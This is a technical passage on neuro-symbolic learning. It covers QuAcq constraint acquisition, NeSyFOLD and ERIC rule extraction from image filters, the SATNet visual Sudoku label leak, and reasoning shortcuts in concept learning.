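QuAcq, which Bessiere and colleagues developed, queries the user instead. It starts with a list of candidate constraints and repeatedly proposes an assignment that satisfies everything learned so far but violates at least one candidate. If the user accepts the assignment, QuAcq deletes every candidate that it violates. If the user rejects it, QuAcq has to find the constraint responsible. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) explains that QuAcq does this by removing blocks of variables and asking again. If the answer changes to "yes", the removed block must contain part of the violated constraint.

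One example is a 2×2 grid with cells a and b above c and d, where each row and column must contain a 1 and a 2. The candidates are the six rules of the form "these two cells differ". A dash marks an empty cell.

| Top row | Bottom row | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | 1 1 | no | some pair must differ |
| 1 1 | – – | no | a and b differ |
| 1 2 | 2 1 | yes | a and d may be equal, and so may b and c |
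| 1 2 | 1 2 | no | another pair must differ |
| 1 2 | 1 – | no | a and c differ |
| 1 2 | 2 2 | no | another pair must differ |
| 1 2 | – 2 | no | b and d differ |

The only candidate left is "c and d differ". No grid of 1s and 2s satisfies the three learned rules and violates this one, so QuAcq stops. The learned rules are therefore equivalent to the true ones, provided that the true ones were on the list and the answers were correct. Like the hinge loss, QuAcq leaves out a redundant rule.

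For 9×9 Sudoku, Bessiere and colleagues gave QuAcq 19,440 candidate rules, six possible relations for each pair of cells. It needed about 6,850 questions on average to find a correct set of about 776 rules. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need 19 hours. In every run, the basic version also spent more than an hour searching for a further question, so it failed to prove that it had finished. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) points out that question-asking methods cannot handle wrong answers. A single mistaken "yes" can permanently delete a true rule.

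A computer can sometimes answer in place of the user. Bessiere and colleagues mention a project that learned constraints on a robot's actions by querying a simulator. Querying a neural ILP this way would be harder. QuAcq requires answers about whether a partly filled grid already breaks a rule, but ILP-Loss's equations can involve all 729 variables, so they usually can't be evaluated until the grid is full. A solver could determine whether the grid can still be completed, but this wouldn't show whether it already breaks a rule, because a grid can obey every rule so far and still have no valid completion.

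### Rules outside the language

Fixing the form in advance works only if the true rules have that form. Suppose three cells can each contain 1, 2 or 3, and the rule is that they add up to 6. Seven assignments satisfy it: the six orders of 1, 2 and 3, and three 2s. A learner that can only forbid pairs of digits would learn "at most one 1" and "at most one 3", because two 1s or two 3s never occur in the data. These constraints are easy to read and agree with all the data, but they accept 13 assignments, including 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5.

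With nine cells, digits from 1 to 9 and a required sum of 45, the same learner would find no constraints. Any two digits add up to between 2 and 18, and the other seven cells can always supply the rest, so every pair of digits occurs in some valid row and none can be ruled out.

Costs are more flexible than prohibitions. For two cells with digits x and y, let the cost be

2(x − 5)(y − 5) + ((x − 5)² + (y − 5)²)/8.

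The sum of this over all 36 pairs is the square of the difference between the row's sum and 45. The total is 0 for valid rows and at least 1 for all others, so a pairwise model can represent the rule exactly. It is uncertain whether training would find these costs. Even if it did, the reader would have to interpret 36 tables with 2,916 numbers in all, in which two 9s have a cost of 36 and a 9 with a 1 has a cost of −28. Turning high costs into prohibitions would forbid two 9s, although many valid rows contain them.

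A cardinality learner with a variable for each digit in each cell has the opposite problem. The rule needs coefficients from 1 to 9, but the learner allows only 0 and 1. If the variables instead recorded whether a cell contains at least 1, at least 2 and so on up to 9, the rule would be a single cardinality constraint requiring exactly 45 of the 81 variables to be true. However, the designer would have to know before training to encode the cells this way.

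A learner may also give no sign that the true rule is missing from its language. Bessiere and colleagues report that when the true rules were not all among the candidates, the first version of QuAcq either learned a wrong set of constraints or stopped without returning a set. The second version assumes that the candidates include all the true rules. The rule templates in differentiable inductive logic programming impose a similar limit.

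Defresne and colleagues propose extending their loss to clauses, linear constraints and named constraints from constraint programming. A wider language would cover more rules but would also give the learner more candidates to search. A Sudoku grid has 3,240 pairs of cells and about 261 billion groups of nine cells. ModelSeeker avoids searching most of these groups by looking only at regular ones, such as rows and columns, so it would have trouble with a puzzle whose blocks have irregular shapes.

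## Whether the symbols in the rules mean what their labels say

A short rule is still unreadable if nobody knows what its terms mean. In Sudoku, designers define every variable before training, but rules from a network that classifies photographs refer to unnamed internal units.

### From filters to rules

Image networks are usually convolutional, which means that they consist largely of filters. Each filter responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears in the image. Its output is a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strong the response is at each place. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, keep the network up to its last layer of filters and replace everything after that with rules. Their method has four steps:

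1. **Summarise.** Reduce each feature map to one number, its overall strength.
2. **Binarise.** Count a filter as active if this number exceeds a threshold, which is 0.6 times the filter's average over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation.
3. **Learn rules.** Give the resulting table of 0s and 1s to FOLD-SE-M, a rule-learning program. It looks for conditions that cover many images of one class and few of the others. It then learns exceptions for the images that a rule wrongly covers, and exceptions to those exceptions if necessary.
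4. **Name the filters.** Compare the active regions with photographs in which people have marked every object.

Before the last step, a rule might look like this:

- class 2 if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is not, and exception 1 does not apply

After it, the same rule reads:

- bathroom if there is a bathtub, there is no bed, and exception 1 does not apply

NeSyFOLD builds on ERIC, an earlier system by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020). ERIC uses each filter's average as the threshold, learns the rules with a decision tree, and leaves the naming to people. Padalkar and colleagues compared the two systems on photographs of rooms and traffic signs. In the table, "sparse training" means they first retrained the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class.

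| | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 5 rooms | 10 rooms | 43 signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of NeSyFOLD's original network | 97% | 94% | 85% | 70% | 98% |
| ERIC: accuracy | 89% | 81% | 63% | 36% | 73% |
| NeSyFOLD: accuracy | 92% | 84% | 64% | 42% | 75% |
| ERIC: fidelity | 89% | 82% | 65% | 39% | 73% |
| NeSyFOLD: fidelity | 93% | 85% | 67% | 46% | 75% |
| With sparse training: fidelity | 93% | 87% | 70% | 49% | 85% |
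| ERIC: conditions | 52 | 118 | 171 | 208 | 626 |
| NeSyFOLD: conditions | 28 | 49 | 131 | 131 | 418 |
| With sparse training: conditions | 12 | 16 | 30 | 65 | 99 |

NeSyFOLD's advantage in accuracy may come partly from better networks. On a task with desert roads, driveways and highways, its rules were 79% accurate and ERIC's were 75%. The networks they came from were 89% and 84% accurate, so the rules lost about 10 and 9 percentage points. The difference in the size of the rule sets is clearer, since NeSyFOLD produced 23 rules with 60 conditions and ERIC produced 32 rules with 176. But on a task with five rooms, NeSyFOLD produced more rules than ERIC, 52 compared with 36, according to Padalkar, Wang and Gupta's 2023 workshop paper on NeSyFOLD.

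In the workshop paper, NeSyFOLD's fidelity on the ten-room task was only 23%. The 46% in the table comes from a later version, which learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident.

### What binarising loses

Both systems discard a lot of information before they learn any rules. Reducing a feature map to one number removes the pattern's position, so a bathtub on the left looks the same as one on the right. The threshold then removes the strength of the response. With a threshold of 9.5, responses of 9.4 and 9.6 count as opposites, while 9.6 and 30 count as equal.

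Padalkar and colleagues say fidelity drops as the number of classes grows because more filters then matter, and binarising each one loses information. The results for sparse training support this explanation. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) went further by training the filters to produce nearly binary outputs from the start, much as neural DNF models do with their weights. This made the rule sets 53% smaller on average and brought their accuracy to within about 3% of the original network's.

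### What the labels measure

To name a filter, NeSyFOLD takes the ten annotated photographs that activate it most and keeps only the regions where the filter responds. It then scores each kind of object by the share of those regions it covers. The label includes every object whose score is within a set margin of the highest. With a margin of 0.1, if cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the label is "cabinets and door".

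Padalkar and colleagues call this score "intersection over union". That measure normally divides the overlap by the combined area of the object and the active region, but their formula divides by the active region alone. If a cabinet covers 1,000 pixels and a filter responds to 100 of them, all on the handles, the filter scores 100% for "cabinet", while the usual measure would give 10%. The label therefore shows that the filter responds to something on cabinets, but not that it responds to cabinets in general.

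The ten images that activate a filter most strongly may also be unrepresentative. If a filter's average activation is 10 and its standard deviation is 5, its threshold is 9.5, so it may count as active in about half of all images. With 4,000 training photographs of each of three rooms, that is about 6,000 photographs, most of which activate the filter far less than the ten used to label it.

The workshop paper prints a complete rule set for kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms that illustrates the problem. Eight different filters have the label "cabinet", with numbers to tell them apart. After substituting the exceptions, the main rule for kitchens requires all of the following:

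- cabinet 1
- cabinet 4 or cabinet 8
- cabinet 2, or no bed
- cabinet 5 or cabinet 6, or no combination of countertop, toilet and sink

Padalkar and colleagues translate this rule as "it has cabinets and no countertop-toilet-sink combination and no bed". But the rule accepts a room with a bed if the filter "cabinet 2" is active. If all eight "cabinet" filters detected cabinets, they would always be active together, so the rule would reduce to "kitchen if there are cabinets" and the bed would be irrelevant. The rule therefore depends on differences between the eight filters that their shared label doesn't describe.

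Familiar words can also make a meaningless rule sound reasonable. A second rule set, for roads, ends with "forest road if not road 2". Padalkar and colleagues suggest that this covers forest roads without a particular type of road. As printed, the rule can never apply, because two earlier rules already classify every image without "road 2" as a driveway. One covers images with a certain kind of house, and the other covers images with neither that house nor "road 2".

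To test the labels, Padalkar and colleagues checked by hand whether the named object was visible in the region where the filter responded. If a label named several objects, only one had to be visible, so longer labels did better. They checked only active filters, so the test cannot detect a filter that misses beds. A condition such as "no bed" is reliable only if the filter is active whenever there is a bed.

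In another test, they used a network trained on deserts, highways and lakes. They wrote a new rule, "beach if sand and water", using the filters labelled "sand" and "water", and it recognised 690 of 1,000 photographs of beaches. The two filters clearly respond to something useful, but they tested the rule only on beaches, so the result doesn't show how often it would mistake a lake shore for one.

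Some filters have no obvious name. When Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten images that most strongly activated one of ERIC's filters, they found mostly forests with something in the middle, such as a car, a lake or planks of wood. They named the filter "TreesMisc". One of ERIC's rules for desert roads requires grass and no tree trunks, tree tops or "TreesMisc", and a reader can only guess what the last condition means. The filter may detect a real regularity for which people have no word yet, as Townsend and colleagues suggest, or it may respond to several unrelated things. Padalkar and colleagues allow for the second possibility by letting one label name several objects.

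*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) describes a method that also considers images that do not activate a unit. In one version, a program looks for a concept that separates images with at least half the maximum activation from images with none. This should avoid labels such as "wall" for a unit that is active in some rooms with walls and inactive in others. But it ignores activations between these two levels, and a threshold like NeSyFOLD's may well fall there.

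### Leaked labels in SATNet's visual Sudoku

NeSyFOLD names its filters after training. Other systems learn to recognise concepts and reason about them at the same time. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), for example, a network receives 3×3 grids of handwritten digits that stand for X, O or blank. It learns three output units together with a logical formula about them, and the researchers then name each unit by checking which digits activate it.

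SATNet learns constraints from solved puzzles. Its developers connected it to a network that reads handwritten digits and reported that the combination solved 63.2% of visual Sudoku puzzles. SATNet appeared to have learned the rules of Sudoku while also solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how to match images to symbols without labelled examples.

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) found that the training had in fact supplied the labels. SATNet's output covers all 81 cells, including the given ones, which it passes through unchanged. Training should have ignored the given cells, but it compared them with the correct digits too. This is harmless when the input is already symbolic, because the given cells are always correct. But with images, the given cells contain the digit network's readings, so the comparison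 directly trained that network to recognise each digit.

Chang and colleagues removed the leak and repeated the experiment ten times. The figures are average percentages of test puzzles solved.

| | With the leak | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic digits | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Images of digits | 11.9 | 0.0 |

The average with the leak is so low because eight of the ten runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the digit network learned to read the digits before SATNet began to solve puzzles. SATNet's success with symbolic digits and Li and colleagues' decoding of its rules both still stand.

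The system had difficulty even with a much easier grounding task. It had to activate the one of ten outputs that matched an image of a single digit, with SATNet between the digit network and the outputs. When the digit network and SATNet learned at the same rate, accuracy was 20% and nine of ten runs did no better than chance. Making the digit network learn 100 times more slowly raised accuracy to 96%, and further tuning raised it to 99%. An ordinary network in SATNet's place averaged 72%.

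*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) repaired the visual Sudoku system without the leaked labels. A program first sorted the images into groups by shape, without identifying the digit in each group, and the group labels were used to train a digit reader. SATNet then learned the rules and which digit each group represents together, using the solutions for the blank cells. For example, if the solution puts 1 to 8 in the blank cells of a row, the one image in that row must show a 9. This conclusion depends on the rule against repeats, so the system has to learn the rules and the digits at the same time.

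The repaired system solved 64.8% of puzzles, compared with 66.5% for SATNet with leaked labels. It works only if the initial grouping is at least about 88% accurate, and four of ten grouping runs were less accurate than that. Topan and colleagues found that a programming error partly caused SATNet's frequent failures with leaked labels, and corrected it.

Later, *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reported solving 93.5% of the puzzles in SATNet's visual data set without labels for the given digits. A network can therefore learn to ground the digits without a separate grouping step, although this one does not produce readable rules.

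### Correct rules on wrong concepts

Once the leak was gone, SATNet solved no puzzles, so its failure was easy to see. But a system can also solve every test case with the wrong concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

Suppose that a network reads two handwritten bits, and a fixed rule outputs their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Training checks only the output. If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, this happens:

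| Actual bits | Correct output | Bits as read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The rule and every output are correct, but every bit is wrong. No test of the outputs can reveal the mistake, however many images it uses. The mistake would matter if someone reused the network with another rule, such as "both bits are 1", which would give the wrong output for the first and last rows. The mistake would also mislead anyone who asked why the output was 1 and was told "because the first bit is 1 and the second is 0".

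When the rule is learned as well, the symbols can differ from their labels in more ways. If the correct rule is "both bits are 1", a network that inverts the bits can compensate by learning "neither bit is 1". Naming the units after training, as *Logic of Hypotheses* does, can help here. Someone who sees that a unit is active for images of 0 can name it "this bit is 0", and the learned rule becomes "neither bit is 0", which is correct.

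### When shortcuts arise

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) gives a formal condition. Write c for the concepts in an input, β(c) for the output that the rule gives, and α for a way of relabelling the concepts. A shortcut exists if α changes some concepts but

β(α(c)) = β(c).

For exclusive-or, α inverts both bits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one in the constraints, and treats the search for them as a constraint problem. In its example, an addition task, a network can swap two digits without violating any constraint.

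The training data determine which symmetries remain. Suppose a network must read the digits 1 to 4, gives each digit a different reading, and is told only the sums of pairs during training. If the only pairs are 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both sums are 5, and eight ways of reading the digits fit. Adding the pair 1 + 1 = 2 fixes the readings of 1 and 4 but still allows the network to swap 2 and 3, so two ways remain. Adding 1 + 2 = 3 leaves only the correct one.

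Sudoku's rules stay the same if the nine digits are relabeled in any of the 362,880 possible ways. A system that learned only whether grids of images were valid could therefore never find out which image is a 9. Topan and colleagues' system could find this out because it had the correct digits for the blank cells.

The number of readings that fit the rule also depends on the network's design. If the network reads each bit separately, only the correct reading and the inverted one fit exclusive-or. If it processes both images together and can assign any pair of bits to each combination of images, 16 readings fit, because two pairs of bits give the right output for each of the four combinations.

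### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. If a network reads each bit separately, one labelled bit rules out the inverted reading. The network that reads both bits together needs labels for all four combinations, because a label for one gives no information about the other three.

Another remedy is to require that a second network can redraw the images from the concepts. This rules out readings that give different inputs the same concepts, which reduces the 16 readings to four. Inversion remains, because the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is 1. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limitations of both remedies. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result about bounding the risk of shortcuts.

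If the data cannot determine the right concepts, a model can at least be uncertain about them. For an image of 0 and 1, the ideal answer in the exclusive-or task is a 50% chance of "0, 1" and a 50% chance of "1, 0". A network that estimates each bit independently cannot give this answer. If it assigns each bit a 50% chance of being 1, it also allows "0, 0" and "1, 1", and the output is wrong half the time. Training therefore pushes it to commit to one reading, even though the data don't show which one is right.

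*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* lists three existing ways to handle this ambiguity. One trains several models to differ from each other and combines their answers. Another adds a penalty that favours equal probabilities for all the readings that fit. The third lets the network estimate the concepts jointly instead of one at a time. None of these methods can identify the correct reading, but an engineer could use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label.
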